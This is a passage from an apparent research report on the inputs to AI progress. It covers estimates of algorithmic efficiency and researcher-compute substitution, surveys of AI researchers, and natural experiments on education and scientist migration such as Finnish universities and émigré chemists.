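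Counts of papers on language also leave out ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a standard part of the Transformer that owes much to computer vision. When they instead measure research effort by a lab's own staff and compute, they leave out the academic work that the lab builds on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the labs, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r.

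### Compute and better methods in language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods reduce the compute language models need for the same performance by a factor of about three each year. This estimate predates reasoning models and covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

In that paper's main model, a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether new methods had changed how quickly performance improves with scale, and found little sign of it in their data. However, experiments by Gundlach and colleagues did show gains that grow with scale. They put the gain at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. By their account, developers who kept increasing their compute have become tens of thousands of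 times more efficient, while builders of small models have seen gains much closer to those from better hardware.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two newer estimates that cover the whole training process. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate a gain of 3.5-fold a year, and Ho (2026) estimates tenfold. The paper also notes that the training needed to match GPT-2's pretraining performance fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, well above Gundlach and colleagues' figure for small models.

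The next table shows how much the results depend on this number. "Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The third column shows the share of its growth (on a logarithmic scale) that came from better methods if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year. The last column uses the shortcut to calculate r from Ho and Whitfill's figures for 2022 to 2025, which imply that OpenAI's research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year.

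| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Share from better methods | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 21% | 0.35 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 38% | 0.80 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 42% | 0.95 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 45% | 1.09 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 60% | 2.00 |

Estimates of the share of the growth that comes from better methods range from a fifth to three fifths. Even an exact split would not separate people's contribution from that of machines, because researchers need compute to find better methods. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the methods which help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and check. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such methods can look unimpressive in small experiments. If they are right, a shortage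 of chips would slow algorithmic progress too, and extra researchers would achieve less at a lab with little compute.

The estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so they don't show whether AI that did all the research would accelerate its own progress. The effect of hiring people is less uncertain. If a lab like OpenAI doubled only its staff, its research effort would rise by 26 percent, equal to about ten weeks of its usual growth. The lab would eventually be about ten weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

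This result is the same in every row of the table, because a higher r means a larger gain from hiring but also faster progress without it. The lead in the GATE example was longer, at 15 months, because the research workforce there grew by only 75 percent a year and the example attributed none of the progress to compute. Ten weeks would be an overestimate if part of the lab's progress comes from growing research elsewhere. The figure also depends on Ho and Whitfill's rough weight of 0.33 for staff.

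Cunningham and colleagues use the same ratio of growth rates in a broader calculation, which they call tentative, that includes AI's own help with research. In their model, acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15 percent more productive. They use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising.

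### Whether researchers can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the labs used far more of it per employee. From the relation between these two changes, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

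In their second version, which counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate drops to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The result changes so much because the largest training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so near-frontier experiments became more expensive, and their cost rose faster than wages.

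Both estimates come from 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The figures for research compute are cruder still, because Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run never changed, although the second estimate is supposed to measure how labs combine those experiments with staff. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

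Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 percent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The two sources may define training differently. An error in the ratio would matter little if it was the same every year, but outsiders can't check whether it was.

The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices another way. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 means researchers and compute are weak complements, or roughly Cobb-Douglas given the margin of error. Both also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

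### Inputs that rise together

Better records would help, but they can't separate the effects of inputs that always grow in step. Erdil and colleagues demonstrate this with Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy. The number of researchers and the level of productivity have a correlation of 0.974 over 67 years. If the aim is to estimate λ and β separately, the information in those 67 observations shrinks to

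67 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3.4

or about as much as three uncorrelated observations would provide. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ was zero. Most of AI's records are much shorter.

A high correlation is less of a problem for estimating r, the ratio of λ to β, because steady growth in both series is enough to estimate it. This is one reason r appears so often in the literature on AI. But r describes only the eventual effect of an increase in research effort. The immediate effect depends on λ, so two fields with the same r could respond to a hiring programme at very different speeds.

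Economists can sometimes avoid the problem by using an instrument, something that changes an input but has no other influence on progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for Stockfish and found none they trusted. Whitfill and Wu used local wages, which affect what a lab pays its staff but should not otherwise affect its research, and their results barely changed. However, an instrument for wages can't correct any errors in the assumed figures for research compute.

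Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of research labour. Total staff at frontier labs grew about two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, but the public figures don't separate researchers from everyone else. AI systems now do some of the research too. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed nothing before 2025, but considered that doubtful for 2024. Most of the records also end before pretraining accelerated in 2026.

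Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the amount of compute that labs spend on running AI models for research. They ask labs to publish that figure, along with spending on experiments, the training compute of recent models, and staff numbers by role and seniority. Total research spending would be useful too, but only with a suitable price index, because compute gets cheaper quickly and salaries do not.

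## What AI researchers say drives progress

AI researchers know things that headcounts and spending records leave out, such as why a project stalled or which experiments a team could not afford. Two groups have asked them what drives progress. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked about the whole field's past decade, and the top answer was cheap computing. Researchers put skilled people first when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, asked mainly about their own projects.

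### A decade with half as much

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest of these surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published the year before at any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15 percent) replied. For each of five inputs, they asked people to estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if only half as much of that input had been available.

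AI Impacts had asked almost the same questions twice before, in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The table shows the median answers from both surveys.

| Input | What respondents imagined | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | half as many researchers, of the same quality | 30% | 25% |
| Computing costs | a 5-fold fall instead of a 20-fold fall | 50% | 60% |
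| Training datasets | half the effort on their size and availability | 40% | 50% |
| Funding | half the budget, in universities and companies | 40% | 35% |
| Algorithms | half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

In 2023, respondents again expected the greatest loss from more expensive computing, and the smallest losses from halving researcher effort or halving progress in algorithms. Algorithms had ranked higher in the earlier surveys, where their median tied for first in 2016 and for second in 2022. Researcher effort had the lowest median in both of those surveys. Each 2016 median comes from only 59 to 71 answers, so a difference of five or ten points between years may be due to chance.

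The ranking is less informative than it looks, because the imagined changes differ in size. Losing half the researchers is a twofold cut, but if computing costs fall 5-fold over the decade instead of 20-fold, a lab with the same budget can buy only a quarter as much computing at the end. AI Impacts chose the computing figures to halve the fall on a logarithmic scale, which is reasonable for something that changes exponentially. But the number of AI researchers was growing too, so a matching question would have asked about a workforce that grew half as fast, rather than one that was half the size throughout.

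The answers about researchers give a rough elasticity. If half the researchers would have made 75 percent of the progress, λ is about 0.42, because 0.5^0.42 is 0.75. The 2016 median gives 0.51. Both are near the 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for testing on the chess engine Stockfish. This conversion ignores that a smaller workforce uses up the easy ideas more slowly. GATE's values allow for that, and they imply that ten years with half the researchers would reduce progress in software efficiency by only about 11 percent (on a logarithmic scale). Respondents ranked researchers last, but their median answer implies that researchers have more than twice the effect that GATE's values imply.

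The low ranking is compatible with another of their answers. In 2023 the median respondent saw about an even chance that, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technology would soon advance more than ten times as fast. With a λ of 0.42 and nothing else in short supply, a tenfold speed-up would take roughly 250 times as much research labour. No hiring programme could provide that much labour, but AI systems might.

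The answers about computing are harder to accept. The median answer in 2022 was that the smaller fall in computing costs would have removed 60 percent of AI progress, but it would have removed only 46 percent even if progress had depended on nothing except the logarithm of those costs. Some respondents may have thought that certain advances would have been impossible with less compute. The 2016 wording may also have raised the answers, since it gave 75 percent as an example for anyone who thought progress was proportional to the computing a dollar buys.

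In 2022 the median estimate of lost progress was 35 percent for halving funding and 50 percent for halving the work on datasets. This is also puzzling, because money pays for datasets as well as researchers and computing, so one would expect halving it to do at least as much damage. Lower prices might explain part of the gap, because labs with smaller budgets would bid less for the same people and chips. Respondents may also have been guessing quickly at questions they had never considered before.

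Opinions varied widely on every input in 2023, and Grace and colleagues received many more answers of 0 and 100 percent than they expected. They suspect that some people misunderstood the question. For example, someone who thought it was about how much progress would remain would write 100 to mean no loss. Grace and colleagues still see the fairly even results as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver. This evidence seems weak, because such confusion would also make the five inputs look more alike than respondents thought they were.

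### What researchers would spend more on

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, report CSET's survey of AI researchers in the United States. They wanted to know whether lack of access to compute was the main obstacle to research, as supporters of a proposed $2.25 billion national AI research resource believed. They collected 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones between late spring and July 2022. Of those who finished, 67 percent worked in academia and 29 percent in industry.

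Gelles and colleagues asked respondents about the project from the previous five years that they thought had contributed most to their field. Ninety percent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. The survey also asked what respondents would do first if the budget of their current project doubled. Fifty-two percent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

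Respondents' reports about their own projects fit this pattern, though less neatly. Over the previous two years, they had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. About 43 percent had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76 percent had at least sometimes revised one for that reason, so a shortage of compute affected many projects without stopping them.

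The same people ranked the inputs differently for the field as a whole. The next table shows how many strongly agreed that each factor had driven AI progress over the past decade or would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
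| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Respondents rated each factor separately, so 59 percent is not the share who thought compute mattered most. Only the changes for compute and algorithms are statistically significant.

### Why the two surveys disagree

The surveys mostly agree when their questions match. Compute ranked first when AI Impacts asked what had driven the field, and again when Gelles and colleagues asked the same question. An input can account for much of a field's past progress because its supply grew enormously, but that growth may also mean that a typical researcher no longer lacks it. After a 20-fold fall in computing costs, for example, a university group might have more machine time than its staff can plan experiments for.

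"People" also means different things in the two surveys. AI Impacts told respondents to imagine fewer researchers "of the same quality", so its question was about numbers. The 90 percent in CSET's survey were rating knowledge and skill. Only 32 percent of CSET's respondents strongly agreed that having more researchers had driven past progress, which put that factor near the bottom of the list. Researchers in both surveys therefore seem to value skilled colleagues much more than a larger field. This supports Tadepalli's objection to relying on headcounts.

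Some respondents also had compute at no added cost to their projects. Among academics, 82 percent used machines on their own premises, and 46 percent used only those. Their institutions had already paid for the machines, so it made sense to spend a larger project budget on salaries. When Gelles and colleagues asked which government resources would be useful, 268 people chose compute and 148 chose technical staff, although 325 chose grants, which they could spend on anything.

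People also choose work that suits their equipment. One respondent wanted more compute but wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Such a person would rarely reject or abandon a project for lack of compute, even if they had chosen their field because they lacked it. The survey therefore probably understates how much compute shapes research. It may also do so because respondents overrate their own role. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, CSET itself warned that researchers might overrate their own importance.

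The biggest problem is that few of these researchers worked near the scale of a frontier lab. Gelles and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, each of which is one hour's use of one of the chips that run most AI research. Their highest bracket was for people whose most demanding project used at least 500,000 GPU-hours, and it had so few people that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the bracket below. A cluster of 10,000 chips uses 500,000 GPU-hours in about two days.

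Within the survey, heavier users worried more about whether they would have enough compute to contribute in future, and academics with the heaviest use worried most. They were also more likely to have changed their plans for lack of compute and to agree that it drives progress. It would be reasonable to expect still greater concern at frontier labs, though neither survey sampled their staff separately. The way those labs spend money is consistent with this. Ho and Whitfill's guess is that compute takes about two thirds of a frontier lab's research budget, while only a fifth of CSET's respondents would put extra money there first. (The share of an existing budget can differ from the best use of the next dollar, so the contrast is only suggestive.)

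CSET concluded that more compute does not always promote AI progress, and that talent matters more in some ways. This is a fair conclusion about the typical American AI researcher in 2022, and worth taking seriously for a government that wants universities to publish more research. It is much less relevant to how quickly the best models improve, because a handful of companies build those models, with budgets very different from the typical researcher's.

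### How good their judgement has been

Researchers have also made predictions that can be checked against later events, unlike claims about what would have happened with half as many researchers. In the earliest relevant survey, from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to creating a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They invited about 550 people, including the 100 most cited AI authors, and 170 replied. Respondents could choose several approaches from a list.

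Of the respondents, 48 percent favoured cognitive science, the study of how minds work. Integrated cognitive architectures, which combine abilities such as memory and reasoning in one design, got 42 percent, as did algorithms that neuroscientists might discover in the brain. Fewer respondents favoured artificial neural networks (40 percent), faster hardware (37 percent) and large datasets (36 percent). Today's leading systems rely on all three, since they are neural networks that developers train on enormous datasets with very fast hardware.

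The most cited authors gave much the same answers as everyone else, except that none of them chose whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software. Being highly cited doesn't seem to have given them much better foresight. Müller and Bostrom's survey did not include more researchers or more money as options, so it can't show whether experts would have judged those inputs any better.

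AI has progressed in mathematics much faster than researchers forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for university students, within about 34 years, and of routinely and independently proving theorems worthy of top journals within 43 years.

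By 2023 respondents had cut the second figure to 22 years. They also gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. One of those problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The survey's task was stricter because it allowed no human help after the initial instructions, whereas Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced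 me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Still, a 50% chance by 2050 now looks much too cautious.

Researchers have also been too optimistic at times. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker in under six years, but those surveyed in 2023 still placed this in the future. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) and found that the predicted dates for 15 of them had moved later since 2016. A simple correction, such as halving every forecast, would therefore have made some forecasts worse.

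Small changes in wording also moved the answers by decades. In 2023, some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, which implied 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 for machines doing every task but 2116 for machines doing every occupation, although the two events are nearly the same. Wording probably affects answers to the questions about inputs too, where respondents had to imagine a decade that never happened.

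Recent news also affects researchers' opinions. Their forecast for machines doing every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. A survey from mid-2022 is therefore a poor guide to what researchers think limits them now.

CSET's respondents predicted that better algorithms would matter more in the decade to 2032, and compute less. The evidence so far is mixed. Mertens and colleagues credit compute with most of the performance at the frontier up to March 2025, but in the highest of the newer estimates, better methods account for the larger share of growth in effective compute. Even if the prediction proves right, researchers may need as much compute as before to find better algorithms.

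## Natural experiments on education

No study isolates the effect of general education on AI progress. The evidence is about invention in general, and comes mostly from reforms that changed who could study science or engineering, including those in Finland and Italy, and from records of who later obtained patents. These reforms were real changes, whereas survey respondents could only imagine a different supply of researchers.

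### Whether more degrees lead to more inventions

Engineers patent far more than other people, but inventive people may be more likely to study engineering. Toivanen and Väänänen (2011), in *Education and Invention*, used the spread of universities across Finland to estimate the effect of the degree itself. Before 1959, Finns could take a university engineering degree only in Helsinki or Turku, both in the south. Universities in Oulu, Tampere and Lappeenranta began to offer one in 1959, 1965 and 1969, which made the degree available much closer to home for many people.

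Toivanen and Väänänen compared Finns born between 1932 and 1963 by the distance from their birthplace to the nearest such university when they turned 18. They use distance as an instrument, which assumes that it affects invention only through people's choice of degree. Being 100 kilometres closer raised the chance of taking the degree by about a tenth. People who became engineers because a university was nearby each produced, on average, about 0.3 more US patents between 1988 and 1996. By a rough calculation, Finnish inventors would have obtained 13 to 20 percent fewer US patents without the three new universities.

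These estimates are imprecise. The 0.3 estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.6. Toivanen and Väänänen acknowledge that the estimate would also be too high if the areas around the universities already had more inventive industries.

Among people born in Tampere's province, the share who became engineers rose from 3.1 to 4.0 percent after Tampere's university opened, and the share who became inventors rose from 0.18 to 0.28 percent. Both shares fell slightly in Helsinki's province over the same period. The comparison is less clear for Oulu because Helsinki's university was expanding at the same time, and the share of engineers rose by more percentage points around Helsinki than around Oulu.

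The 0.3 is also about two and a half times the gap in patents between engineers and otherwise similar Finns. Toivanen and Väänänen attribute this to the new universities attracting unusually inventive people who would not have moved across the country to study. If they are right, adding places to an existing course may achieve less. They tried to estimate the effect of extra places separately, but the data were too weak for a useful estimate.

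Italy's reform had more mixed results. Until 1960, only pupils from academic high schools could study science or engineering at university. A 1961 law admitted graduates of industrial technical schools, at first in limited numbers and from 1965 without a cap. *Scientific Education and Innovation* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2017) covers 46,473 people who finished high school in Milan between 1958 and 1973, 869 of whom later patented something. Among those who left school between 1965 and 1968, the share of technical students who earned a science or engineering degree rose by 17 percentage points relative to academic students. But technical students as a group did not become significantly more likely to patent, and those who left school from 1969 on became about one percentage point less likely to.

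This average combines opposite changes. Before the reform, 7.4 percent of technical students with grades in the top quarter became inventors. That share fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, or roughly half, after the cap was removed. The share rose by 1.2 points among the other technical students who left school between 1965 and 1968. Bianchi and Giorcelli also matched technical students who took the new degrees with similar ones from before the reform. By this comparison, a degree made the students with lower grades 5 to 8 points more likely to patent.

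The best technical students had usually worked for manufacturers, where they were "very close to industrial processes, close to machines", as Bianchi told Kellogg Insight (2017). Part of their job was to improve the machines, which led to patents. A degree let some of them become self-employed engineers or civil servants instead, and few people in those jobs patent anything. Students with lower grades mostly stayed in industry and were more likely to become managers. Companies often list managers as inventors, so some of the rise in these students' patents may reflect their rank more than new ideas.

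The loss among the top students may matter less than it appears. Those who took degrees did not become significantly less likely to obtain US patents, which cost Italians more and so probably cover better inventions. The degrees also moved technical students' inventions towards chemistry, medicine and computing, which might satisfy a government trying to build up a new field even if total patents did not rise. Still, the Italian results suggest that not every extra science graduate becomes a researcher, since a degree also qualifies people for attractive work outside research.

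### Finding the people who would invent

Only 1.9 percent of the Milan students ever patented anything. Half of those inventors had at most two patents, while the top 1 percent had about 31 or more. Because a few people produce so many of the patents, it matters a great deal whether they reach a career in research.

Each year the International Mathematical Olympiad gives teenagers from around the world the same six problems, so their scores are an unusually direct measure of talent before a career begins. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the careers of 4,710 contestants who competed between 1981 and 2000. Those with higher scores tended to have more success in research. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department. But contestants from low-income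 countries published 34 percent fewer mathematics papers and received 56 percent fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same scores.

This is a comparison of people with similar scores, not a natural experiment, and those people may still differ in ways that bias the estimates. If contestants from poor countries had less coaching, for example, the same score would indicate more talent, and the estimates would understate the loss. On the other hand, some of the missing mathematicians may do valuable work outside research, as Agarwal and Gaule concede in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World’s Math Talent Is Going to Waste*.

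Agarwal and Gaule estimate that contestants would have produced about 10 percent more papers if those from poorer countries had published as much as equally talented contestants from rich ones. The contestants wrote more than 15,000 papers, so the gain would have been about 1,500 papers over several decades, which is small for a whole science. But the calculation covers only people who had already reached a national team, so it leaves out talented children who never heard of the contest or never had a teacher who could prepare them for it.

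The gaps are far larger when researchers look at all children. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patents to tax records. It found, as Agarwal and Gaule report, that children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to become inventors as children born in Alabama. Differences in early mathematics scores explained only part of the gap between rich and poor.

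Bell and colleagues also studied children whose families moved. Those who moved to an area with many inventors when young were more likely to become inventors, usually in the same kinds of technology. Girls were more likely to invent if the area had many women inventors, but the number of male inventors made no such difference. The researchers think role models and personal contacts are more likely causes than better schools, because better schools alone would not easily produce such specific effects. Families who move early may differ from those who move later, but that would not easily explain why only women inventors made this difference for girls.

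Family background matters in Finland too, although incomes there are much more equal. *Parental Education and Invention*, which uses data on 1.45 million Finns, finds that a parent's master's degree greatly increases a child's chance of becoming an inventor. A comprehensive-school reform in the early 1970s markedly weakened this effect. That could mean that children of less educated parents began to invent more, which would add to the number of inventions, or that children of highly educated parents began to invent less.

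These studies make a better case for helping likely inventors into research than for giving everyone more schooling. Toivanen and Väänänen surveyed research on whole countries and found at best weak support for the idea that education causes economic growth. However, nobody has compared the two policies directly, and likely inventors are hard to identify in advance. Agarwal and Gaule cite a Finnish study in which scores on an army intelligence test had only a fairly weak relationship with later invention. Finland's new universities reached inventive people without anyone identifying them first, so wider access can be a way of finding them.

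In an article on the University of Bath's *Invisible Geniuses* page, Agarwal and Gaule suggest that exceptional talent may be important in computer science too. This seems likely, given how highly AI researchers rated skill in CSET's survey, but Agarwal and Gaule's own evidence covers only mathematics.

### Who teaches the next AI researchers

In AI, student interest has grown much faster than universities' capacity to teach. CSET studied this gap using records of computer science departments, because few sources count AI teachers separately. In the American departments that answered an annual survey, the number of students tripled between 2011 and 2020, from 60,661 to 182,262. The number of teaching and research staff grew only 43 percent, from 4,363 to 6,230, so the number of students per staff member rose from about 14 to about 29.

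The shortage was probably worse at the doctoral level. Most of the new staff had teaching-only posts. The number of tenure-track staff, who usually supervise doctorates, grew by only 27 percent. CSET estimated that at least 900 tenure-track professors in the United States could supervise doctoral research in AI. In 2018 more than 90 percent of departments said they had too few staff, and 62 percent had limited entry to popular courses or planned to. Swarthmore College allocated places by lottery.

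CSET found little support for the common view that technology companies caused the shortage of professors by hiring them away. The share of departing professors who left for industry had stayed between 11 and 18 percent for nearly two decades. Departments filled 70 to 80 percent of their tenure-track vacancies within a year, much as before. CSET concluded that universities had created too few posts, probably because their budgets were too rigid. The vacancy figures are weaker evidence than they look, since a department that hires from another university fills its own vacancy and opens one there. Departments may also avoid advertising posts they expect to have trouble filling.

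About 170 to 260 new computer science PhDs a year had taken academic jobs since 2000, with little change even as student numbers rose sharply. By 2020, more than three went into industry for every one who went into academia, which implies that at least 680 a year took jobs in one or the other. Only some of them specialised in AI. Among doctoral students in AI, 71 percent were still interested in academic research, compared with 90 percent for research in industry, so a lack of posts may have kept more of them out of academia than a lack of interest.

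These records end in 2020, before ChatGPT launched and frontier labs rapidly grew their staff. Companies may compete harder for professors now, so CSET's finding about the causes of the shortage could be out of date.

A move to industry doesn't necessarily slow AI progress. A new PhD who joins a frontier lab can contribute to research immediately, while one who teaches contributes partly through students who graduate years later. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, tried to measure what students lose when professors leave. They identified 211 AI professors in North America who left their universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018, 149 for jobs in industry and 62 to start companies. They then studied 504 graduates who founded AI startups.

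When more tenured AI professors left a university, fewer of its later graduates founded AI companies. An increase of one standard deviation in departures four to six years before graduation was associated with nearly 5 percent fewer founders. Their companies also raised about 20 percent ($1.66 million) less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin suggest that students who had already enrolled could learn something from a professor before he or she left, whereas later students could not. The effect was strongest for professors of deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's leading AI systems, and for those at top universities.

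Professors did not leave at random, so something else about their universities could have caused the decline. Gofman and Jin's best evidence against this is that startups in other kinds of information technology showed no similar decline. The universities also continued to attract as many doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships as before. This makes a general decline at the affected universities unlikely, but changes specific to AI are harder to rule out. For example, companies may have started to recruit AI graduates from the same universities as professors. Gofman and Jin doubt this, partly because the effect was strongest at top universities, which employers already knew well.

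Even if the effect is real, it concerns startups, not research. Graduates who did not found a company may have joined a lab, and professors may have achieved more in industry than they would have at a university. Google's recruits included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. Fewer student startups could therefore coincide with faster progress in frontier AI research.

### How long a larger class takes to matter

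Suppose researchers work for 30 years and graduating classes are all the same size until a policy makes each new class 10 percent larger. After ten years, a third of working researchers come from the larger classes, so there are about 3.3 percent more researchers in total. If the elasticity of progress with respect to researchers is 0.4, as in GATE, AI advances about 1.3 percent faster that year, or about five extra days of progress. With an elasticity of 0.8, the weight Douglas and Verstyuk gave to labour, it advances about 2.7 percent faster, or ten extra days.

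Recent graduates make up a larger share of researchers in a young, growing field. If classes were already growing 13 percent a year, the rate at which American computer science enrolment grew from 2011 to 2020, the last ten classes would make up 72 percent of all researchers. The same policy would then have more than twice the effect after ten years.

| Situation | Extra researchers | Faster progress at 0.4 | Faster progress at 0.8 |
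|---|---|---|---|
| Constant classes, after 10 years | 3.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Constant classes, after 30 years | 10% | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| Classes growing 13% a year, after 10 years | 7.2% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

These figures assume that the extra graduates are as good as the others and just as likely to go into research, which the Italian results give some reason to doubt. They also don't account for faster progress using up the easier ideas sooner. With GATE's values, a workforce that stays 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been eventually puts AI software only about two months ahead.

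The ten years start when the first larger class graduates. An engineering degree in Finland took five years, and Toivanen and Väänänen counted patents from 1988 to 1996, roughly two to four decades after the new universities began teaching engineering.

Frontier labs can't wait that long. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that OpenAI's staff grew by 10 percent about every six weeks between 2022 and 2025. Labs can grow that fast only by hiring people who are already trained, including people from other companies, sciences and countries. A child who starts school in 2026 is unlikely to join them before the 2040s, and AI may do much of the research by then.

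## Natural experiments on the movement and loss of skilled researchers

A trained researcher can start contributing to a new employer within weeks, but hiring one usually takes that person away from another employer or country. Most studies measure only some of the resulting gains and losses. As an invented example, suppose a researcher writes two papers a year at home and three after moving abroad, but takes a post from a local researcher, who then writes one fewer. The new country gains two papers a year and the old country loses two, so the world total doesn't change.

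### Chemists who fled Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university staff. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, traced all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. The authorities dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

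Moser and colleagues looked at 166 classes of American patents in which these 535 chemists had been active. The émigrés had patents in 60 of them, and the other 106 served as a comparison. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31 percent in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

Because the émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow in America anyway, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933 as an instrument. The chemists had not chosen those fields with American prospects in mind. The estimate rose to 71 percent. They think the simpler estimate is too low because British universities hired many of the most prominent refugees, and antisemitism kept others out of the most promising fields in America. However, the effect shrinks noticeably when they allow for each class's earlier trend, so some of it may be earlier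 growth continuing.

The émigrés' own patents explain almost none of the increase, since they never much exceeded ten a year. Established American inventors did not become more productive. The growth came from people who were new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Moser and colleagues infer from this that invention grew overall, although some of the newcomers may have left work that the data don't cover. The émigrés' co-inventors became especially active after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s, so much of the benefit took a decade or more to arrive.

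The 26 professors were responsible for only part of this. Younger German chemists worked in the same fields, and Moser and colleagues treat the professors as a marker for a larger movement of refugees.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals of scientists from German universities with the bombing of university buildings in the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations at first, and losing 10 percent of facilities reduced it by 0.05. Output recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals. According to Moser and colleagues, Waldinger's earlier work attributed the lasting decline to weaker hiring afterwards, not to any harm to the colleagues who stayed.

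Whether people matter more than equipment depends on how easily a lab can replace what it loses. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* studied fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists recovered quickly when they lost only standard equipment, but their output fell substantially and for a long time when they lost equipment and materials they had built up for a particular purpose. AI chips are standard products, but a frontier lab needs so many of them that it could not replace them quickly. Waldinger's result is therefore good evidence that skilled people are hard to replace, but only weak evidence that compute is easy to replace.

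The chemists could not have kept their posts in Germany, so welcoming them in America saved research that would otherwise have stopped. But the world may have been no better off than if nobody had dismissed them.

### Soviet mathematicians and a fixed number of posts

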